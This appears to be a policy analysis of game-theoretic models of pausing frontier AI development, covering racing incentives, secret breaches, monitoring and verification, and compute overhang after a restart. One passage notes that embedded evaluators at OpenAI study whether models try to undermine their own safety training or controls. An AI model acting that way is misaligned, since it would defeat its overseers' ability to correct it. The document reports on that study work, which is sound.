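In Gan's model, each lab chooses a research share once and sticks to it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), instead models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed.

Their model has a *safety threshold*, the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle. The threshold rises steadily, at a fraction *g* of the firms' full speed. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below it. Above it, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any moment, and a wider gap never makes one less likely. Because the danger depends on this gap, it continues during a pause until the threshold reaches the frontier.

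Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways the firms might behave. In the racing strategy, both always go at full speed. In the pacing strategy:

- The firm that is behind races until it draws level.
- The firm that is ahead may race a little further, then waits for safety or its rival to catch up.
- Once they are level, they wait for safety if they are above the threshold, then advance only as fast as safety does. If they are too far above it, they race instead.

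Which strategy can last depends on how the danger of racing compares with two cutoffs. Suppose each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate *α*, and each unit of its rival's lowers them at a rate *β*. Full speed adds 1 − *g* more units per period than pacing. One cutoff is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is how much faster each firm's profits grow if both race. The other is (1 − *g*)*α*, which is how much faster a firm's profits grow if only its own extra progress counts.

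| Danger of racing | What the firms do | What a leader that slows down can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Race | The rival catches up and keeps going |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either race or pace | It depends on which strategy the rival is following |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pace, because endless racing no longer pays | The rival catches up, then slows too |

One of their examples uses *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and sets the danger at 0.9, in the middle region. If a leader with a small head start slows down and its rival is pacing, the rival catches up and both then stay safe. If the rival is racing, the leader gives up its head start in exchange for a brief period of safety and ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start. This is the assurance game from the start of the report, in which both firms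 would prefer that both pace but neither can bring that about alone.

A follower races at first whether or not it plans to overtake the leaders. If American leaders paused and Moonshot went at full speed for the next few months, that would not reveal its plan. Its behavior once it caught up would be much more informative.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less by slowing to match it. If the danger is a constant 0.3 in the example above, it is below both cutoffs and the firms race. If safety advanced at 90 percent of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the firms would no longer benefit from racing forever. But if safety is already far behind the frontier, the leader races even under the pacing strategy, because by waiting it would lose too much growth and stay exposed to danger for too long. A pause may therefore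 be hardest to sustain when safety research has the most catching up to do.

All of this also assumes that firms can see each other's progress, and hidden internal models make pacing harder.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which a firm that stops can never restart. If one firm stops early, the other continues alone until further progress adds more danger than profit. Beyond a certain capability level, however, each firm stops as soon as it sees the other stop. A leader that stops well before AI becomes very dangerous should therefore expect its rival to overtake it, but if it stops later, its rival might stop too.

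### When the paused leader is a country

Most of the developers outside a partial pause could be Chinese, so governments' responses also matter. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both states, while a winner that paused has no such risk.

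One paper describes four possible situations between two states. In "Safe Harmony" both pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" each will pause if it expects the other to. In "Subversion", which is what a partial pause would look like, the leading state pauses and the one behind races to overtake it.

Their formulas show when this happens. Suppose the winner takes everything, and the leading state would win 90 percent of the time if both states paused or both raced. If the leader pauses while the trailing state races, the trailing state's chance of winning rises from 10 to 33 percent. With the other settings in their first example, the trailing state pauses too only if a catastrophe would be at least 3.7 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. The leader is willing to pause against a racing rival once that ratio reaches about 1, so it pauses alone when the ratio is between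 about 1 and 3.7.

If the two states start level, the same formulas show that at a ratio of 2, for example, each would pause if it expected the other to. A state that is far behind is harder to persuade to pause because it has almost no chance of winning unless it races. Persuading it is easier if losing is less harmful. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of a safe victory, the 3.7 falls to 2.3.

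Roussel and colleagues use "pause" loosely, though. Even when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but without the risk. The results therefore apply better to a slow, careful race than to a complete halt.

### Where the models disagree

Gan finds that a voluntary slowdown would not last because it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh find that a slowdown can last without enforcement if racing is dangerous enough. The results differ mainly because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other. A firm that speeds up can expect its rival to race too, so it gains less. Real developers can also change their plans, which favors Fudenberg and Koh's approach, but they can respond to their rivals only if they notice what those rivals are doing.

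The models also differ in which labs add to the danger. In Gan's, every lab does, so a lab that nearly stops removes almost a third of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's, only the most advanced firm does, so stopping one of several equal leaders removes none. If Gan's model used that rule and the rivals still chose 35 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to roughly 70 percent, instead of to 57. The 27 percent result would shrink to about 7 percent. Gan's approach seems better for accidents that any lab could have, and Fudenberg and Koh's for dangers that appear only at a new level of capability.

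A third disagreement is about what rivals should know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capabilities, including its own, because a leader that can't see a close rival has less reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh favor openness, since firms can respond to a rival's progress only if they see it. Fudenberg and Koh's argument is more relevant to a pause, which depends on participants responding to each other.

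Researchers agree more about the effect of the number of competitors. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually increase the danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting the same resources among more firms leads the firms to spend more of them on speed and less on safety. In large enough markets, the firms in their model race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. A shared risk of disaster therefore does not guarantee that developers outside a pause will hold back.

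### Customers, investors and unequal labs

None of these models accounts for changes in labs' revenue or investment. Gan leaves out what labs earn from customers during the takeoff period, so a lab loses no income when it moves chips from customers to research. In reality, an outsider that attracted a paused lab's customers would first need chips to serve them, which could slow its research. Later, the extra revenue would help it buy more chips. Investors might also move their money to companies that were still advancing.

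A rival could cancel the slowdown that Gan finds without spending much more money. If it cut research from 50 to 35 percent of its compute, it would need 43 percent more compute to do as much research as before. In the model, compute grows by that much in about three months anyway.

The assumption that labs are equal is also unrealistic, but Gan's formula for how much a lab gains from speed can be applied to unequal labs too. With the same prize, a lab with more than a one-in-three chance of winning slows when a rival slows a little, while a lab with a smaller chance speeds up because it has less to lose and its chance has improved. If a pause raised a lab's chance from 10 percent to 50, the lab would still have more reason to hurry than before. It would have less reason only if its chance rose above about 69 percent, because it would then have little competition left. Moonshot might therefore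 speed up if Anthropic paused alone, but slow down if every serious competitor paused.

An analyst can make a first estimate by calculating the catch-up time for both responses. By the simple formula in the previous section, a follower that is five months behind and gets half of its progress from copying the leader would catch up in 6.9 months if its own research continued as before. It would take 7.9 months if it cut its research as much as the rivals Gan describes, and 6.1 months if it instead got 43 percent more compute.

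## What happens if a participant secretly resumes

Participants can't respond to a secret breach until they discover it. With a known non-participant, they can take its progress into account when choosing the length of a pause, and adjust as it releases new models.

The *response window* is the time the other participants have to detect the breach and respond before the defector gains a decisive advantage. If the defector would need twelve months to overtake a paused leader, and the leader needs two months to restart, someone has to discover the breach within ten months.

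### Gan's agreement game

Gan adds a game to the takeoff model to find out when two rivals would agree to pause and then keep their word. The players are countries, a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. They move in this order:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race.
2. If the follower accepts, each country pays for the monitoring.
3. Each country decides whether to keep pausing or secretly resume.
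4. If only one has resumed, the monitoring may expose it within the response window.
5. If it does, the other country chooses whether to restart or go on waiting. A discovery after the window closes comes too late to matter.

Before the cost of monitoring, the payoffs in Gan's main example are:

| | Follower pauses | Follower resumes |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
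| **Leader resumes** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and another 4 for controlling the most powerful AI. A country that gets away with a breach gains all the control, and otherwise the two share it equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one resumes and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Pausing together is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + ½ × 4) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country. Gan states that there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and control.

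This is a true prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement depends on the threat that a country will restart if it discovers a breach. The threat is credible here because that country gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting.

### Monitoring has to deter, and both sides have to want to pay for it

A country that secretly resumes gets 1.0 if the monitoring catches it in time and 3.2 if it doesn't. If *q* is the chance of being caught in time, resuming yields an average of 3.2 − 2.2*q*, compared with 2.5 for keeping the agreement. Monitoring therefore deters a breach once *q* exceeds 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 percent.

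Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of times a month it would expose a breach that was under way. With a response window of *w* months,

*chance of catching a breach in time = 1 − e^(−mw)*

For a twelve-month window, *m* has to be at least 0.032. At that minimum, a breach would go on for 31 months on average before anyone found it. This is surprisingly little monitoring, but a six-month window requires twice as much.

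Each country must also gain more from pausing together than it loses to monitoring. The gain over racing is 1.5 and the loss is 27*m*, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056. With that much monitoring, the chance of catching a breach reaches 32 percent only if the window is at least 6.9 months long. If the window is shorter, the two countries could still deter each other with more monitoring, but they would rather race than accept it.

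Deterring a breach is much easier than reliably catching one. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that resumed would still go undetected 68 percent of the time. Even the highest level either country would pay for would catch only about half of breaches within twelve months. To catch 90 percent, each country would have to spend about 5.2, twice what the agreement is worth to it. The pause therefore depends heavily on each government judging the odds correctly. A government that valued winning more than its rival believed, or underestimated its chance of being caught, might resume anyway.

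### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Neither country advances during the pause, so the capability gap stays the same. But Gan assumes that their compute keeps doubling every six months, so the later the follower resumes, the more chips it has and the faster it catches up. In the table, the response window is the follower's catch-up time, assuming the leader can restart immediately.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
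|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile when the last column falls below 1.0, which happens after 18.9 months. Neither country's models have changed by then, so nobody could see the problem in benchmark scores.

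Inspection rules that are strict enough on the first day of a pause can also become too weak later. If inspectors reliably found a breach within ten months, the leader could respond in time to one that began on the first day. But if the breach began a year into the pause, the follower would overtake the leader 8.61 months later, before inspectors found it.

Small changes to the assumptions move the date a long way:

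| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55 percent of the control in an open race | 10.8 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

The planned pause lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, the follower no longer has time to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule, so the 31.8 months marks where the game stops applying, not where cooperation fails.

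These dates do not forecast how long a real agreement would last. Gan's risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent are lower than those in the rest of the takeoff model, where an uncontrolled race by one developer ends in catastrophe 75 percent of the time. When Gan uses the model's own risks in the game, a race looks so dangerous at first that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so the follower does not believe the leader's threat to restart. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research, and cooperation is worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the 75 percent risk is lowered to 25 percent, the threat is believable from the start, but pausing offers so little benefit that cooperation lasts only until month 0.1.

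The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive. But in Gan's 36-month run, the overtaken leader restarts on schedule and still finishes the takeoff period first. The follower's breach is therefore dangerous only if a temporary lead matters regardless of who finishes first, for example because the follower could use its AI against the leader before the leader recovered.

Gan's result that the window shrinks is much more reliable than any particular date. It assumes only that compute keeps growing during the pause and that the follower can use it for research. An agreement could bring the restart date forward or require faster detection as time passes. Gan suggests applying the same analysis to Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's main example, the window would run out less than a third of the way through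 a pause of that length.

### A developer outside the agreement makes a breach more tempting

Gan's game has only two players, and both can join the pause. In a partial pause, a third developer keeps working, so the participants benefit less from pausing and have less to lose by secretly resuming.

Suppose the outsider's progress in the main example lowers the value of pausing together by a tenth, from 2.5 to 2.25, and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. The required chance of detecting a breach then rises from 32 percent to 43, and the most each country will pay for monitoring falls by a sixth. The shortest workable window rises from 6.9 months to 12.2, slightly longer than the follower's window on the first day, so the agreement can't start. An outsider would probably lower the other payoffs too, which would soften the effect, but its progress would still make secret breaches more attractive.

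### Close rivals have less time

A follower that relies less on copying catches a paused leader sooner, which shortens the response window. If copying provides 41 percent of the follower's initial progress instead of 81 percent, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 2.5 months instead of 18.9. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months and requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the one in the main example. The two countries would pay for that only if monitoring cost half as much, in which case a response window of 3.45 months would be long enough.

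If the two participants are equally capable, a secret breach puts the defector ahead immediately, and monitoring can't catch it in time. They can still reach an agreement if a small lead isn't worth much. If a breach becomes decisive only after the defector has made as much progress as a full-speed developer makes in the first twelve months of the takeoff period, cooperation is worthwhile for 12.4 months. If six months' progress is enough to be decisive, cooperation is never worthwhile.

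Anthropic and OpenAI were about level in late 2026, so a pause between them would resemble this case more than Gan's main example. The numbers describe countries and can't be applied to companies, but two level companies would also need faster detection than a leader and a distant follower would.

The participants can do better by also agreeing to do the same amount of safety research during the pause and verifying it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this lowers the risk of catastrophe by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10 percent risk in the game raises the value of pausing together from 2.5 to 2.6. A country that cheats would lose this benefit, so cheating becomes slightly less attractive, monitoring becomes slightly more worthwhile, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. Verifying the research adds to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement still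 lasts past month 18.9 as long as the total cost rises by less than 27 percent.

### When progress stays hidden until release

Fudenberg and Koh assumed in the main version of their two-firm model that each firm could see how capable the other was. They also analyzed a version in which a new AI model stays hidden for a fixed lag before its developer releases it. A firm that breaks the agreement can then race unseen for the whole lag, and it keeps the lead it has built when its rival notices and starts racing too, so a longer lag increases the gain from breaking the agreement.

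The effect of the lag depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is below the lower of the model's two cutoffs, the firms race however short the lag is. If it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can last however long the lag is, because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even for a firm that nobody is watching. Between the cutoffs, pacing can last only if the lag doesn't exceed a maximum.

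Their formula gives that maximum for the example in the previous section, where the cutoffs were 0.5 and 1. The calculation assumes a constant danger above the safety threshold and uses the example's discount rate of 3. At a danger of 0.6, pacing breaks down if the lag is long enough for the defector's hidden lead to bring more than about 9 percent extra profit before its rival's response takes effect. At a danger of 0.9, the limit is about 84 percent. Transparency therefore matters most when racing is only moderately dangerous.

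In this model, hidden capability brings no benefit and poses no risk until the developer releases it. Real developers use unreleased systems in their own research, so a secret breach would probably benefit them sooner than it does in the model, and it could cause an accident before any outsider knew the system existed.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR see internal work. But more openness doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* models firms that can never restart once they stop. In one version, each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If the delay is usually long, both may race forever, because neither expects the other to notice in time that it has stopped. With faster detection, each firm is tempted to wait until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. When the firms trust each other only moderately,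 better monitoring can therefore make an early stop impossible, and still better monitoring can make it possible again. A common start date for the pause would remove some of the temptation to wait.

### What outsiders can check in 2026

Chips and data centres are the easiest things to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how governments could locate AI compute, confirm that known compute is not being used for a large training run, and confirm that a model evaluation is genuine. Many of the ideal tools don't exist yet, but inspectors with physical access to data centres can often do without them.

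In Plan A, the United States and China declare their compute, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and all training takes place in audited clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several ways to check such declarations. Inspectors could visit suspected sites, compare a building with its design plans as nuclear inspectors do, and use cameras to check that nobody moves or tampers with the chips. Suppliers' records, news reports and whistleblowers could point them to undeclared data centres.

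Several of these methods require installing equipment first. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that countries could verify compliance with rules about AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes needs special-purpose verification hardware inside the data centres. Verification on that timeline could help with a pause in 2029 but would be of little use for one in December 2026. In August 2026, IFP, an American think tank, recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures.

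Chip counts reveal much less about what researchers are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a limit on pretraining compute as a stand-in for dangerous development, because nobody yet understands AI safety well enough to write a more precise rule. A pause that also covered small experiments, new algorithms or later rounds of training would be harder to verify. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, acknowledges that harmless AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work.

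External evaluators working inside the companies could see much more of this. Amodei calls embedding them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models couldn't have caught July's OpenAI breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests could also miss a secret training run, because it may never produce a model that outsiders can test.

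By November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of the assessments are fairly narrow:

- According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their own safety training or controls. OpenAI has set limits on their access but agreed that they may describe those limits publicly.
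- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models' behavior after training.

Altman had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilot in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but wrote that it did not meet Altman's commitment. An even bigger limitation for verifying a pause is that the evaluators, like the auditors under the White House accord, assess safety. To confirm that a company had stopped, they would need to see its training schedule and how it uses all its chips.

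They would also have to report quickly. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for raising urgent concerns. Quarterly reports alone would be too slow for a pause between close rivals. If a breach began the day after a report, the other participants might not hear of it for three months, which would leave them about six weeks of a 4.4-month window to restart. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. During a pause, their findings would also have to reach rival companies.

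Companies and governments may resist this much openness even if they can afford it. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to verify an agreement can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a laboratory has stopped training may also learn how it trains. Gan's monitoring costs don't include this risk, so the highest level of monitoring that real governments would accept may be lower than the game suggests.

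### How one breach can end the pause for everyone

The simplest way to punish a breach is to end the agreement. Two firms both pace until either departs from the agreement, and then both race forever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can hold both firms to a safe pace if both do better by pacing than by racing. With more than two participants whose pledges depend on one another, one breach can lead to others, just as one refusal can.

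A grim trigger is a poor rule if the evidence might be wrong. The monitoring in Gan's game never raises a false alarm, but real inspectors might mistake safety research for a breach, or find a small violation that a government or board never approved. If every finding ended the pause, participants would have good reason to ignore doubtful ones, which would weaken the threat.

Proposed responses range from asking questions over a hotline to destroying data centres. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could also be used to ask about a suspected breach. GovAI's procedures for urgent concerns could serve the same purpose inside a company. For proven breaches, Alaga and Schuett's contracts between developers include financial penalties, while *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* proposes a treaty and considers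 responses from sanctions to destroying infrastructure. Fudenberg and Koh mention other work that would sustain cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. Such a severe threat might deter a deliberate breach, but carrying it out on ambiguous evidence could start a war.

A participant can also restart gradually. A leader that discovers a breach while it is still ahead only has to match the pace of the follower's own research to keep its lead. If the follower mostly copies, that pace is slow, so the leader could resume slowly while inspectors investigate and stop again if the alarm proved false. Developers that were level when the pause began don't have this option, because the defector is already ahead when they find out.

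## How much delay is left after work resumes

A pause usually delays later AI capabilities by less than its own length. The *net delay* is how much later a capability arrives because of the pause, after accounting for any faster progress once work resumes. During the pause, participants keep receiving chips and opening data centres that they ordered earlier, and they can adopt methods that outsiders publish. They then restart research with more compute than they had when they stopped. Researchers call this accumulated compute an *overhang*.

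### From a twelve-month pause to a five-month delay

In Gan's takeoff model, compute doubles every six months, and a lab needs four times as much compute to double its research speed. Its research speed therefore doubles every year, leaving aside the help from better AI. Getting through the takeoff period takes a fixed amount of work, so a lab that works twice as fast gets through it in half the time.

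If the work a lab does in its first twelve months is one unit, it would do two units in its second year and a total of 2^(*t*/12) − 1 units after *t* months without a pause. The 18-month takeoff therefore requires 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.83, units of work.

Suppose the lab pauses for the first twelve months:

1. Its capacity doubles while it waits, so *s* months after restarting it has done 2 × (2^(*s*/12) − 1) units.
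2. It finishes when that reaches 1.83, which makes *s* equal to 12 × log₂ 1.914, or 11.2 months.
3. The takeoff period ends at about month 23.2 instead of month 18, a net delay of 5.2 months.

If the same pause begins at month 15, the lab has already done 1.38 units of work and has 0.45 left, which would have taken three more months without the pause. It resumes at month 27 with twice the capacity and needs 1.6 months to finish. The takeoff period ends at about month 28.6, a net delay of 10.6 months. The lab restarts at double speed in both cases, but it has much less work left after the late pause, so it saves less time.

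These dates are calculations from the model, not forecasts. Gan's general formula gives the end of the takeoff period, *T*, for a pause of *d* months that starts at month *z*:

*2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(z/12) × (2^(d/12) − 1)*

The help from better AI drops out because a pause doesn't change how useful the AI is at each level of capability.

| Start of a 12-month pause | Work left, in months at full speed | Time needed after restart | Takeoff period ends | Net delay |
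|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year before the takeoff period | 30 | 20.8 months | Month 20.8 | 2.8 months |
| Month 0 | 18 | 11.2 months | Month 23.2 | 5.2 months |
| Month 6 | 12 | 7.0 months | Month 25.0 | 7.0 months |
| Month 12 | 6 | 3.3 months | Month 27.3 | 9.3 months |
| Month 15 | 3 | 1.6 months | Month 28.6 | 10.6 months |

The first row extends the same law of progress back by a year. It best represents a pause in the near future, since the takeoff period may not begin until 2027 or later. If the law already holds, such a pause would delay the end of takeoff by less than three months.

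The longer the pause, the larger the share of it that remains as delay after work resumes. For pauses starting at month 0, the net delay is 2.4 months after a six-month pause, 12.5 months after a two-year pause and 21.6 months after a three-year pause. The first year of pausing adds 5.2 months of delay, the second adds 7.3 and the third adds 9.0.

The net delay is also smaller for capabilities that come later. If a lab pauses for a year at the start, its first new capability arrives twelve months late. A capability it would have reached at month 12 arrives 7.0 months late, and the takeoff period ends 5.2 months late. A rival could therefore still use the whole twelve months to overtake the lab, even though the lab later recovers more than half of the lost time.

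### If compute grows more slowly

Gan's assumption about compute is close to the historical trend for training. On 2 December 2026, Our World in Data used Epoch AI's database to report that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, doubling every 5.7 months. But that figure describes individual training runs, while the formula requires all the compute a lab can use for research. The database also has no compute estimate for about half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones.

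A pause could also slow a participant's growth. If customers leave for newer models from other companies, the participant has less money for chips and may give up rented computing capacity. The table repeats the calculation for several cases. In the second and third rows, compute grows more slowly whether or not the lab pauses, and takeoff at full speed still takes 18 months.

| Change to the main calculation | Net delay, pause at month 0 | Net delay, pause at month 15 |
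|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 months | 10.6 months |
| Compute always doubles every 9 months | 6.7 months | 10.9 months |
| Compute always doubles every 12 months | 7.6 months | 11.1 months |
| Compute doubles every 12 months, but only during the pause | 8.4 months | 11.2 months |
| Compute stands still during the pause | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| The lab restarts with half the compute it had | 16.1 months | 13.1 months |

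A pause that badly hurts a company's finances can therefore delay that company by longer than the pause itself. Companies would also resist such a pause more strongly. If they can keep selling their existing models, their growth may hardly slow, and the first row is the better guide.

### Algorithms matter, but researchers need compute to find them

Accumulated chips would seem less important if progress comes mainly from better algorithms. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), offered new evidence on this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to OpenAI's suggestion of limits based on perplexity. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set performance records, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations,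 and he credited rapid algorithmic progress.

By comparison, the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database is about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Kaplan's figure covers only most Claude models, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the most advanced ones may have used more.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many recent gains came from algorithms and that progress could accelerate without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also called compute an important foundation of AI development.

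Both can be true, because researchers use compute to look for better algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithmic progress accounts for 60 to 80 percent of AI progress, and lists compute for experiments as one input to algorithmic progress. Kaplan's disclosure is about the size of a training run. The net delay depends on how much faster researchers find improvements when they have more chips for experiments, and nobody has measured that effect well.

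The net delay depends heavily on how much extra compute speeds up research. If research speed rose in direct proportion to compute, a year's pause at month 0 would leave a net delay of 2.8 months. If a lab needed 16 times the compute to double its research speed, the delay would be 7.6 months, and if extra compute didn't help research at all, it would be the full 12 months. Someone who believes that algorithms matter more than compute can't tell from that belief alone whether the net delay will be long or short.

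Better AI speeds up research too, but it doesn't accumulate during a pause the way chips do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. If so, a paused lab would miss the main source of recent acceleration, and chips alone might not double its research capacity in a year. But a lab with more chips could run more copies of the AI researchers it already had.

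### Ideas that researchers save for the restart

The calculations so far assume that participants learn nothing useful about building stronger AI during the pause, but Alaga and Schuett warned that private research could cause a sudden jump when work resumed. In Gan's model, such research would need very little compute. Under the square-root rule, a lab that uses 4 percent of its usual research compute for small experiments keeps a fifth of its research speed.

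Suppose the lab does this for a year and applies everything it has learned on its first day back. If the pause starts at month 0, the lab's capability jumps from 0 to 0.04 on the model's scale, and the net delay falls from 5.2 months to 4.4. If it starts at month 15, capability jumps from 0.49 to 0.81, and the net delay falls from 10.6 months to 9.4. The second jump skips progress that would have taken the lab more than two months at full speed, so nobody could study the systems in between.

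In practice, some results from small experiments would not carry over to larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help little, or even hurt, in small training runs but become valuable in large ones. In his invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Researchers who could run only small experiments might reject such a technique. But if they already knew it worked, it would help them more after the pause, when they had the chips for a larger run.

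Improving training data may need less compute than improving the models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of methods and datasets published between 2019 and 2025. Better data made pretraining 12 times as efficient over that period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, so the proportions may differ for frontier models. Still, a pause that banned training but let companies collect and filter data could leave them a major source of progress.

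A limit on pretraining alone would leave labs even more ways to make progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that labs could use the time to find better training methods. OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested such a limit, acknowledged that it would not cover advances outside pretraining, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026).

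### When a fast restart is dangerous

A faster restart shortens the delay, but it doesn't necessarily make AI more dangerous. To isolate the effect of speed, Gan examined a pause during which safety research achieves nothing. In his model, each step to a stronger system adds the same risk however quickly the lab takes it, while existing systems add risk every month.

A lab that restarts with more compute spends less time at each later level, so it accumulates less of the monthly danger. But during the pause, the model it already has still poses a danger. At month 0 that model is fairly safe, so a year's pause starting then adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard (the monthly dangers added up), while moving faster afterwards removes 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points from 75 percent at full speed. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the existing model is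 dangerous enough that waiting adds more risk than the faster restart removes.

The result assumes that a step is equally dangerous at any speed. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whom Gan cites for the opposing concern, note that catching up quickly could add risk if doubling the speed of these steps more than doubles the monthly danger from them. Developers might then have too little time to notice a problem with one model before they built the next.

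Gan's formulas can be used to test this, assuming that a step becomes twice as dangerous when a lab takes it twice as fast. After a one-year pause at month 0, the lab resumes at twice its original speed and is still about 35 percent faster at the end of the takeoff period. The extra danger outweighs the time saved, so the pause raises the probability of catastrophe by about 2.7 percentage points instead of lowering it by 4.7. A pause at month 15 looks worse, because the lab would cross the most dangerous levels almost twice as fast.

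The AI Futures Project warns that if an international agreement leaves a lot of compute unused, a very fast takeoff could follow when the agreement ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also lists such a compute overhang among the ways a pause could backfire.

Participants can avoid the jump by restarting slowly. After a year's pause, compute has quadrupled, so a lab can repeat its original schedule with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. Every capability then arrives exactly twelve months late, and the lab can use the remaining compute for safety research or serving customers.

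Gan simulated pauses on the assumption that safety research works. A one-year pause that starts at month 0 and then returns to the original schedule leaves a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A similar pause that starts at month 1.5 and ends with a full-speed restart leaves a 20 percent chance. The start dates differ slightly, but the controlled restart probably explains part of the gap. To get this benefit, an agreement would need rules for the months after the pause, and each lab would be tempted to restart faster than its rivals.

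### Why the world may be delayed by less than the participants

A non-participant that has passed the paused frontier may reach the end of the takeoff period first. In that case, the participants' net delay no longer measures the world's net delay, which is the time between when the first developer would have reached that point without the pause and when the first one actually does.

If an outsider starts six months behind, has half of the leader's compute and does all its own research, it follows the leader's original schedule six months late and finishes at month 24. If the leader pauses for the first year, the leader still finishes first, at month 23.2. If the leader pauses for the first two years, it finishes at month 30.5, 12.5 months later than without a pause, but the world is delayed by only six months because the outsider finishes first.

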